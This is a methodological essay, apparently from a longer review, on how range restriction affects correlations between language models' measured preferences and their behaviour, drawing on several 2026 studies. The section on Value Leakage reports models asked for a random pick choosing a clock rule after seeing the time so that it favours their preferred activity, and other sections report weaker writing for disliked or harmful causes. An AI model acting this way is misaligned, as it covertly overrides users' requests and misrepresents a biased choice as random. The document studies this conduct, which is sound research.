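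Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, reply that they favour correction whenever the necessary information exists. Reviews of past studies usually lack this information. Sackett and colleagues also consider the settings that Oh and colleagues describe uncommon. Ones and Viswesvaran object that ability tests predict performance about equally well in studies of applicants and of existing employees, which suggests that range restriction is similar in both. *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems* questions this inference, partly because researchers have used the terms for the two kinds of study loosely.

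Hunter and colleagues had meanwhile moved the estimate in the other direction. They applied their indirect correction to the Employment Service data with the same ratio of 0.67 and got a validity of .66. With the later ratio of 0.94, their procedure would give about .41. So the choice of $u$ matters at least as much here as the choice of formula.

Later evidence mostly supports smaller corrections. Steel and Fariborzi (2024) analysed 649 validity coefficients from four periods in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*. They attribute the overcorrection to using national norms instead of the spread among recent local applicants. Applicants for a given occupation have become more alike in ability, which they link to rising education, and corrections are now minimal in about 75% of cases. The uncorrected correlations have fallen too. *A Contemporary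 Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2024) found an average correlation of .16 before correction and .22 after it in studies from this century covering 40,740 people.

The dispute continues, and six of the critics restated their position in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025). The argument against the ratio of 0.67 seems strong, because a national workforce is the wrong comparison for people applying for one job. But making no correction assumes that $u$ is 1, which is also a guess. Estimates for several plausible values of $u$ would be more informative than either .31 or .51 alone.

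### Which pool for a model's preferences?

Psychologists disagree about how much applicants vary, but the applicants are a real population. A task list written by researchers often isn't drawn from any wider set of tasks, and in that case it isn't clear what $u$ should be.

In *Social Priors* (2026), for example, the core tasks are 30 creative ones written by people and 30 tedious ones generated from templates. The researchers chose this contrast because tedium is the largest known preference in the literature. The choice is sensible for studying tedium, but it lets the design largely determine the spread. Suppose the two groups are 4 within-group standard deviations apart. An even mix then has 2.2 times the spread of a single group, and a mix of 50 creative and 10 tedious tasks has 1.8 times, but neither number describes anything outside the study.

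Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used a much broader pool of 6,000 tasks. It includes real chatbot conversations from the WildChat dataset, general instructions, mathematics problems and prompts from two other test sets, including harmful requests. Even in a pool this broad, the choice of tasks affects the results. Across a set of tasks from this pool, the preferences of the default assistant and of an "evil" persona correlated −.15. If the two disagree mainly about harmful requests, adding more of these would make the correlation more negative, and leaving them out might make it positive.

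#### The case for usage data

Researchers can define a pool that doesn't depend on their taste by using records of what people ask a model to do. They can draw a random sample of these requests, have the model choose between them, and measure the spread of the resulting preference scores.

This could save a lot of work when outcomes are much harder to measure than preferences. A researcher could use the model's choices to score several thousand real requests, run only 100 of them as long tasks with human grading, and correct the resulting correlation with a precisely known $u$.

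#### What usage data leave open

Someone still has to decide whose usage to count, because a coding tool and a companion app receive very different requests even if the same model answers them. Counting each request once also gives a different pool from weighting requests by the time they take, and what people ask for changes from month to month.

The corrected correlation depends heavily on these decisions. Here is the ratings example again, in which the selected tasks have a spread of 80 Elo points and a correlation of .29. The three pools are invented.

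| Reference pool | Spread in Elo points | u | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to a coding tool | 100 | 0.8 | .35 |
| Requests to a general chatbot | 200 | 0.4 | .60 |
| The same, with many harmful requests added | 400 | 0.2 | .83 |

If all the tasks follow one straight line with even scatter, each of these figures is correct for its own pool. A corrected correlation is defined only for a particular pool, so readers learn very little from a reported .83 if the study doesn't name the pool.

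Reporting the slope and the scatter would often be better. Here the slope is 3 rating points per 100 Elo points, and the scatter is 8 rating points. Readers can then work out the correlation for any pool. In a pool with a spread of 100 Elo points, preference contributes a spread of 3 points to the ratings, so the correlation is $3/\sqrt{3^2 + 8^2}$, the .35 in the table.

An employer can't find out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, but a researcher can give the model the missing tasks, which is simpler than correcting the correlation. Correction makes most sense when those tasks are too expensive to run or, like some harmful requests, shouldn't be run at all. For tasks that shouldn't be run, the assumption that a single straight line fits the whole range is especially doubtful.

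### When harmful tasks don't follow the line

The correction uses the tasks in the study to predict a pattern among tasks outside it. This fails if preference matters only at the boundary between harmful and harmless tasks.

In the earlier pool, 10% of the tasks are harmful, and their average preference is 4 within-group standard deviations below that of the harmless tasks. The standard deviation among the harmless tasks alone is 0.64 times that of the whole pool. The table shows what a researcher who sees only the harmless tasks would conclude in three cases, assuming no noise.

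| How preference relates to the outcome | Correlation among harmless tasks | Corrected for the pool | Actual correlation in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line for all tasks | .42 | .59 | .59 |
| Only the difference between harmful and harmless tasks matters | 0 | 0 | .59 |
| Only differences within each group matter | .30 | .44 | .19 |

In the second row, no value of $u$ can recover the .59 from a correlation of zero. In the third row, harmful tasks have the same average outcome as the others despite their very low preference scores, which weakens the overall relation. The correction raises the correlation from .30 to .44 when it should lower it to .19.

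Zhou and Ackerman's experiments come close to the second row. Models wrote no better for outcomes they preferred than for ones they didn't. These outcomes came from the top and bottom thirds of each model's ranking within a subject such as countries or policies, so their range was already wide relative to that ranking. Zhou and Ackerman also tested what happened when they told the models that success would fund a harmful cause. Judges preferred the resulting text over text written with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 35.7% to 45.3%). The rate was lowest for grant abstracts, at 29.9%. The researchers had already removed outright refusals, so the effect appears in work the models agreed to do.

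Nobody had placed the harmful causes on the models' preference scales. If they lie far below the other outcomes, which seems likely, writing quality is flat across the ordinary outcomes and drops somewhere between them and the harmful ones. A correction based on the ordinary outcomes would predict almost no effect of preference on quality, while one based on the whole range would predict slightly better writing for every slight increase in preference score. For data like these, the slope among ordinary outcomes and the average difference in quality between ordinary and harmful ones are more useful than a single corrected correlation.

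## Telling a statistical artefact from an absent relation

A narrow range could explain almost any weak correlation between preference scores and behaviour, so it helps to spell out what the explanation assumes. If a correlation is weak only because the range is narrow, then:

1. The real spread of preferences among the options studied is small, compared either with the noise in the scores or with the spread in the reference pool.
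2. The relation between preference and behaviour takes the same form across the rest of the pool.
3. The measure of behaviour is sensitive enough to register an effect of preference.
4. The conclusion at stake is about the wider pool and not only about the options studied.

If one of these is false, the weak correlation has another cause, or it needs no excuse.

### Reasons to doubt each premise

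Models often have strong preferences, so researchers should not assume that preference scores vary little. In all 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested, requests for product recommendations and for ethical judgements scored far below average. But these differences are between types of question, and a study that takes all its tasks from one type may still have a narrow range. The spread depends on the options in each study, so researchers can only guess that the range is narrow until they measure it there.

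Data from a narrow range also can't establish that the same relation holds outside it. Preference may matter only at the boundary between harmful and harmless tasks, which would make the relation a step instead of a line. A different relation outside the range is just as speculative as the same one, which is a reason to test some options from outside the range before assuming either.

The objection to the third premise is that developers train models to do good work whatever the topic. If the training succeeds, a model already does its best on tasks it dislikes, and its accuracy won't depend on preference, however wide the range of preferences. We can tell an insensitive measure from an absent relation by checking whether anything else can change the model's accuracy. If accuracy improves when a prompt tells the model to try harder, the model wasn't doing its best before, and preference could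 have affected its accuracy too.

The strongest objection to the last premise is that a weak relation among everyday tasks, such as the one Eleos found for Claude Mythos Preview, is the right result if the question is only about everyday tasks. This is correct, but it doesn't support the broader conclusion that reports and behaviour are unconnected. That conclusion covers a wider pool of tasks, across which the relation could be stronger than it is among everyday tasks alone.

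### Which test bears on which premise

| Test | Premise | Evidence against a narrow range as the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score the options again, with the same wording and with others | Small spread | The scores agree closely and vary as much as in the pool |
| Report the slope beside the correlation | Small spread | The slope is flat and its confidence interval is narrow |
| Add options chosen to widen the range | Same form | The correlation stays weak |
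| Compare the effect for small and large gaps in score | Same form | The effect does not grow with the gap |
| Include a positive control, a change that ought to affect the outcome | Sensitive measure | The control changes the outcome, but preference does not |
| Work out the largest effect that the data allow | Wider claim | Even that effect would be too small to matter in the pool |

If researchers widen the range by adding a batch of harmful requests, the scores form two clusters, which can't show whether the relation is linear or a step. It is better to rank a few hundred options roughly, pick some from every level, and score those again so that chance errors in the first ranking don't carry over.

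If the positive control also fails, so that neither preference nor an instruction to try harder affects accuracy on a test, the missing correlation provides very little evidence about preferences.

A flat line in a narrow set of tasks can't rule out a fairly strong linear relation in the pool. In the earlier example of judges' ratings, the scatter was 8 rating points, and the spread was 200 Elo points in the pool and 80 in the narrow set. If a researcher finds a slope of exactly zero among 100 tasks from the narrow set, the 95% interval still reaches up to about 2 rating points per 100 Elo points. If the relation is a straight line, a slope that steep would contribute a spread of almost 4 points to the ratings in the pool, which corresponds to a correlation of .44. A slope of zero among 100 tasks from the whole pool would rule out any correlation above .19.

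A mismatch that recurs in one respect also suggests a cause other than range restriction, which weakens a relation but doesn't change its shape. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers and uses those preferences to predict the models' choices in the last round of several games. Models have nothing left to plan for in the last round, so differences in foresight can't explain a wrong prediction. The mismatch was most consistent for the model's own payoff, while for the partner's payoff and the environment it depended on the game and the model.

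### How little sixteen options can show

Before looking for the cause of a weak correlation, it is worth checking whether it is known to be weak. An approximate confidence interval comes from a transformation devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Suppose that stated and revealed scores for 16 values, the number in *Mind the Gap*, correlate at .30. Fisher's $z$ is then 0.310, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{13}$, or 0.277. The 95% interval for $z$ runs from −0.234 to 0.853, which corresponds to correlations from −.23 to .69. The data are therefore compatible with a mild negative relation, no relation or a strong positive one. Chance is enough to explain why the coefficient is .30 rather than .60, even without a narrow range.

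| Number of options | 95% interval around a correlation of .30 |
|---|---|
| 16 | −.23 to .69 |
| 36 | −.03 to .57 |
| 72 | .07 to .50 |
| 144 | .14 to .44 |

For Spearman's $\rho$ the intervals are slightly wider.

Comparisons between models are even less certain. If one model's correlation over 16 values is zero and another's is .60, the difference isn't statistically significant at the 5% level, at least when the two estimates are independent. Showing that one model acts on its values and the other doesn't would require many more values, or the same result with a second set of values.

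### Promised outcomes and the quality of writing

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether preferences work as incentives. They had seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, choose between outcomes within each of four subjects: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. In the first three, each outcome was a number of lives saved, such as 60 giant pandas. The researchers fitted a ranking for each model and subject, then drew pairs with one outcome from the top third and one from the bottom third.

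The model then did each writing task twice. The tasks were essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. Both prompts described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's text won, and only that outcome differed between them. Three other models judged which text was better, in both orders and without seeing the promise.

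Across 8,400 pairs, the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (48.7% to 53.6%), not counting ties. The win rate ranged from 47.9% for translations to 53.8% for grant abstracts, and it was not reliably above 50% in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The judges reached no majority on more than half of the pairs, and out of every 100 pairs, the preferred outcome won roughly 24 and lost roughly 22.

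#### Why a narrow range is a poor explanation

With normally distributed scores, keeping only the outer thirds of a ranking gives 1.21 times the spread of the full set, so Zhou and Ackerman's selection widened the range. The outcomes also differ greatly. Within religions, the top of a ranking typically has 1,000 people saved and the bottom has one. Within animals, the top has 60 humans and the bottom has a cockroach or a jellyfish.

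If preference had a small effect that was detectable only at wide gaps in utility, the win rate should rise with the gap. The gaps ranged from 0.31 to 4.23. Each additional unit of gap multiplied the odds of winning by 1.03, with a 95% interval of 0.93 to 1.14.

The writing tasks were also sensitive enough to show differences between prompts. The version of the prompt that ended with an appeal to make the greatest possible effort won 76.8% of the time. The improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations, and the three exceptions were all translations. Even calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" at the task produced a win rate of 61.2%, though the improvement was reliable in only 10 combinations.

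Asking for effort produced a win rate of 76.8%, which corresponds to a lead of 208 Elo points in judged quality. Promising a preferred outcome produced a win rate of 51.2%, which corresponds to 8 points, or 25 points at the top of its interval (53.6%). The promise therefore had at most about an eighth of the effect of asking for effort. If the win rate rose linearly from 50% at no preference gap, matching the effort instruction would take a gap nearly four times the largest in the study.

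A ceiling on quality does not explain the null result either. Texts written with the effort instruction easily beat those from the ordinary prompt, so the models had room to improve. Texts written for preferred outcomes won 48.6% of comparisons with the ordinary prompt (45.7% to 51.4%). The null result also held for essays when the models could reason before writing.

The positive control also mattered when the researchers chose their tasks. *Do LLMs have desires*, a post about the same project, reports that a strong appeal for effort did not improve scores on three standard benchmarks of science, mathematics and programming. Models apparently do their best on those by default. On LiveCodeBench, the programming benchmark, accuracy was 57.7% with a preferred outcome at stake, 59.5% with a dispreferred one and 57.3% with none. This apparent null result for preferences is much weaker evidence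 than the results from the writing tasks, because the appeal for effort did not improve the benchmark scores either.

#### How much the utility gaps can show

Comparing small and large gaps is less decisive than it looks because Zhou and Ackerman turned off the randomness in the models' answers when they collected the choices. This saturates the scale, so the fitted gap between two outcomes mostly reflects how far apart they rank.

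The scores also seem to be standardised. Their average gap was 2.18, which is the average gap between the top and bottom thirds of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A model that barely cared about any of these outcomes could therefore have gaps as large as one that cared intensely, so the scores alone are compatible with weak preferences in every model. The best evidence against that is the content of the outcomes, since it would be odd for a model to only faintly prefer saving 1,000 people to saving one. Standardisation doesn't affect the comparison of top and bottom thirds, which needs only the order to be right.

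There are also hints of an effect. The win rate was highest, at 57.3%, in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps. According to the post, this came entirely from the political policies, and it seems to reflect worse writing for disliked policies, because preferred ones did no better than an unspecified outcome. The policies that models ranked lowest included a nationwide abortion ban and a wider death penalty. The pattern resembles the drop in quality that the researchers found for harmful causes.

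The other hint comes from the grant abstracts, which were 4.7 words longer (1.8 to 7.5) when the outcome was a preferred one. They were 14.4 words longer after an appeal for effort. The difference for preferred outcomes may well be chance, because the researchers compared many features of the texts and it is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

#### What remains open

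Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models because of the cost. They also acknowledge that unmeasured preferences or other settings could give a different result. All their models had already been trained to be helpful, so the study can't show whether that training removes a link that existed before.

A reader of the post objected that a model can probably tell that the competition is fake. The reply was that harmful causes changed the writing in the same kind of prompt, and that the models rarely expressed this suspicion in their reasoning. This is a good answer, though models may have such a strong habit of refusing to help harmful causes that they do so even when they don't believe the story.

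The effort instruction is also an imperfect control, because developers train models to follow instructions, whereas a promise to save pandas is only an indirect reason to write better. A fairer comparison would be another promise that is known to improve the text, but so far there isn't one. The study therefore shows that preferences have little or no value as incentives for these models in these tasks. It is weaker evidence that preferences have no influence on behaviour at all.

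### The same scores with different outcomes

Researchers can sometimes rule out a narrow range as the cause of a weak correlation without measuring the range. If one set of scores predicts one behaviour well and another badly, the spread of the scores can't account for the difference, because it is the same in both cases. The study by Slama and colleagues allows this comparison. The table gives the rank correlation between each model's preference scores for the 72 possible donation recipients and three kinds of behaviour. For refusals, a positive figure means the model refused more often when the recipients had lower scores.

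| Model | Advice on donations | Refusals to give advice | Accuracy on the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .94 | .57 | .15 |
| B | .96 | .76 | .55 |
| C | .98 | .83 | .64 |
| D | .98 | .66 | −.24 |
| E | .98 | .81 | −.10 |

Noise in the preference scores doesn't explain the last column either. The attenuation formula implies that a correlation of .94 requires the scores to have a reliability of at least .88, unless the two measures share their noise.

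#### Advice and refusals

The correlations with advice are high partly because the questions are similar. To measure preferences, the researchers asked which recipient has the most positive impact on the world. To get advice, they used a prompt in which a user with lottery winnings asks which recipient to donate to. A model that judges impact and advises accordingly will give matching answers even if it has no preferences. The match is good evidence that the scores are reliable, but it does little to show that they measure something that motivates the model.

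Refusals are more interesting because the models weren't asked to rank the recipients. The researchers repeated each request for advice up to 100 times until the model gave a usable answer, and counted the attempts. When a model liked neither recipient in a pair, it needed more attempts than the separate effects of disliking each would predict. Three models also gave different reasons for refusing, saying that donating is a personal decision in 51% to 61% of refusals for the least preferred quarter of recipients and 96% to 99% for the most preferred quarter. So preferences are associated with unrequested behaviour here. Controversy might explain part of this association, if contentious recipients both rank low and make a model more cautious.

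#### Accuracy

The measure used in the reading test was sensitive enough to detect very small effects, such as model C's difference of 0.6 percentage points. The 95% intervals for the correlation are about −.08 to .37 for model A and −.32 to .13 for model E, so a strong positive relation is unlikely in either. Model D's correlation has the wrong sign, which direct selection by score can't cause.

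The differences between models are unlikely to be due to chance. On a second set of 3,270 questions, the correlations were .21, .38, .59, −.29 and .07, close to those on the first set for every model. Model D also refused reading questions more often when a recipient it preferred stood to gain (−.54), while model C refused them less often (.69). The models seem to differ in how, if at all, their preferences affect their work.

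The longer tasks with tools are clearly an insensitive measure. Each model made 2,650 attempts at questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and 800 at hacking challenges from Cybench. If about half of the attempts succeed, the difference in success rate between liked and disliked recipients has a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points on GAIA and 7 on Cybench. An effect as small as model C's on the reading test would go undetected. The researchers had also picked Cybench tasks that models usually solve, which leaves less room for improvement. The result is almost no evidence about small effects either way, even though the recipients came from the extremes of each ranking.

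One gap in the evidence is how strong the preferences are. Slama and colleagues call their scores Elo ratings, but they update each rating only once, adding 32 points for each win above the expected number, so each score is a rescaled win count. A recipient that wins all its comparisons scores 1,136 points above the average, whether the model prefers it strongly or slightly. The ranking still works for rank correlations, but the usual conversion from Elo points to odds doesn't apply.

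Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may overwhelm preferences when the task is to help a user, or that the preferences are learned associations that produce consistent rankings and little else. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right. They also note that they did not directly measure sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

### When behaviour has no room to vary

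*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), which examines cases where a model's values influence its answers against the user's wishes, provides an even cleaner comparison. In one experiment, models rated 100 leisure activities in Los Angeles from 0 to 100, with 20 ratings per activity across five wordings. In a separate conversation, a group of friends who couldn't agree asked the model to pick one of two activities completely at random. The researchers correlated each activity's average rating with how often the model picked it.

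They did this once with no tools, once with a tool that returns the current time to the microsecond, and once with a tool that flips a fair coin.

| Model | No tool | Clock | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | .82 | .53 | .14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .61 | .59 | −.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | .68 | .58 | −.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | .46 | −.24 | −.10 |

A clock should work as well as a coin if the model decides in advance that an even number means the first option, but the models often looked at the time first and then chose a rule that selected the activity they preferred. Claude Opus 4.7 rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. In one run, it decided that an even number meant the mountain. In another, where that rule would have selected the nightclub, it used a different rule and picked the mountain again. A coin leaves less scope for this because heads conventionally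 means the first option.

The same GPT-5.5 ratings gave a correlation of .82 when the model was free to act on them and .14 when it was less free. With 10,000 pairings, each activity comes up about 200 times, and a fair coin alone scatters the selection rates by about 3.5 percentage points. When a model follows the coin, the ratings have only that scatter to correlate with. The weak correlation is real, but it reflects the sensitivity of the behavioural measure rather than a narrow spread of preferences.

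The high correlations also need careful interpretation. The 100 activities include meals, hikes and museums, but also bear hunting, political rallies and a strip club crawl. The controversial activities may raise the correlation in the same way as harmful tasks in a mixed pool. The models' choices may also reflect what is good for the user. Betley and colleagues had the models rate how good each activity would be for the user's welfare and reputation, and these ratings correlated with the choices almost as strongly as the preference scores did. With welfare held constant, preference scores still correlated at .49 with GPT-5.5's choices when it had no tool. For Claude Opus 4.8, the correlation was only .14, and welfare explained its choices better than preference did.

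### Persistence and free exploration

Developers train models to maximise writing quality and reading accuracy, but perhaps control less tightly how long a model keeps trying. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues told models to use a tool to send a small amount of bitcoin to a recipient. The tool always returned an error, and the researchers counted the attempts before the model gave up. They repeated the test 50 times per recipient. Separately, the models rated how much they would like each recipient to get a donation.

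Liking correlated with the average number of attempts at .62 for Claude Opus 4.8, .50 for GPT-5.5 and .42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which looks like the effect on effort that Zhou and Ackerman did not find. These estimates are imprecise because there were only about 16 recipients. The approximate interval for Claude runs from .18 to .85, and the intervals for the other two models extend down to about zero.

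The turn limit and the exclusion of refusals also affect the coefficients. The researchers stopped each run after 300 turns, which cut off 12.5% of Gemini's runs, mostly where it was most persistent, and probably flattens the relation. They also left out refusals. GPT-5.5 refused to send money to the Trump campaign 47 of 50 times, and to a Democratic campaign fund just as often, so its averages for these two recipients come from three runs each. Adding recipients would help much more here than adding runs for the recipients it already accepts.

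The experiment differs from Zhou and Ackerman's in the models, the outcomes and the behaviour, so it doesn't contradict their result. But it suggests that researchers shouldn't generalise from text quality to every kind of effort.

#### Four rooms of letters

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung let three Claude models move freely between four virtual rooms and read letters. One room had letters on topics the model had said it would most like to discuss. The others had coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. Each model had 10 sessions in each condition.

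With no costs or rewards, 42% of the letters Claude Opus 4 read were on the preferred topics, compared with 55% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 26% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. An even split across the four rooms would give 25%. These shares are more informative than a correlation over four rooms, because with only four points the 95% interval around a correlation of .90 runs from −.45 to almost 1.

The rooms differ about as much as the researchers could make them, from favourite subjects to insults, so a narrow selection does not explain Sonnet 3.7's result. But the model may have weaker preferences. Asked 100 times what it would discuss with complete freedom, it mentioned its top three themes 44, 40 and 39 times, while Opus 4 mentioned its own 84, 49 and 42 times. A small real spread is plausible for Sonnet 3.7, and in that case the even reading describes the model correctly.

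Its behaviour was also harder to measure because it usually stopped exploring after five to seven minutes, as if it had read everything. The researchers therefore cut its sessions to half the length of the others.

In another condition, models earned 2 coins for entering a room with their preferred topics and 20 for entering the room with the criticism. Sonnet 3.7 then read an average of 5.8 critical letters per session instead of 2.4. This serves as a positive control because it shows that the model's choice of room could respond to an incentive. However, coins are a much blunter incentive than an interesting topic, and models could collect them by entering and leaving without reading. When preferred topics cost the most, at 20 coins per visit against 2 for the criticism, their share fell to 36% for Opus 4 and 28% for Sonnet 4. Nobody had told the models what the coins were for, so it is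 hard to say how strong a preference these shares imply.

The same study gives another example of scores that are stable between repeats but not between prompts. The models answered a 42-item questionnaire about their wellbeing 20 times. Opus 4's total score averaged 177.7, with a spread of 4.8 between repeats. When the prompt also asked for the answer in a block of code, the spread stayed about the same, but the average rose to 204.0, an increase of more than five times the spread.

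Tagliabue and Dung argue that finding no relation in such tests is harder to interpret than finding one, because the model may lack stable preferences or the method may fail to reach them. A control can reduce this ambiguity. For Sonnet 3.7, the coins make it unlikely that the model would choose the same room whatever the incentive, so weak preferences or poor reports of them are likelier explanations.
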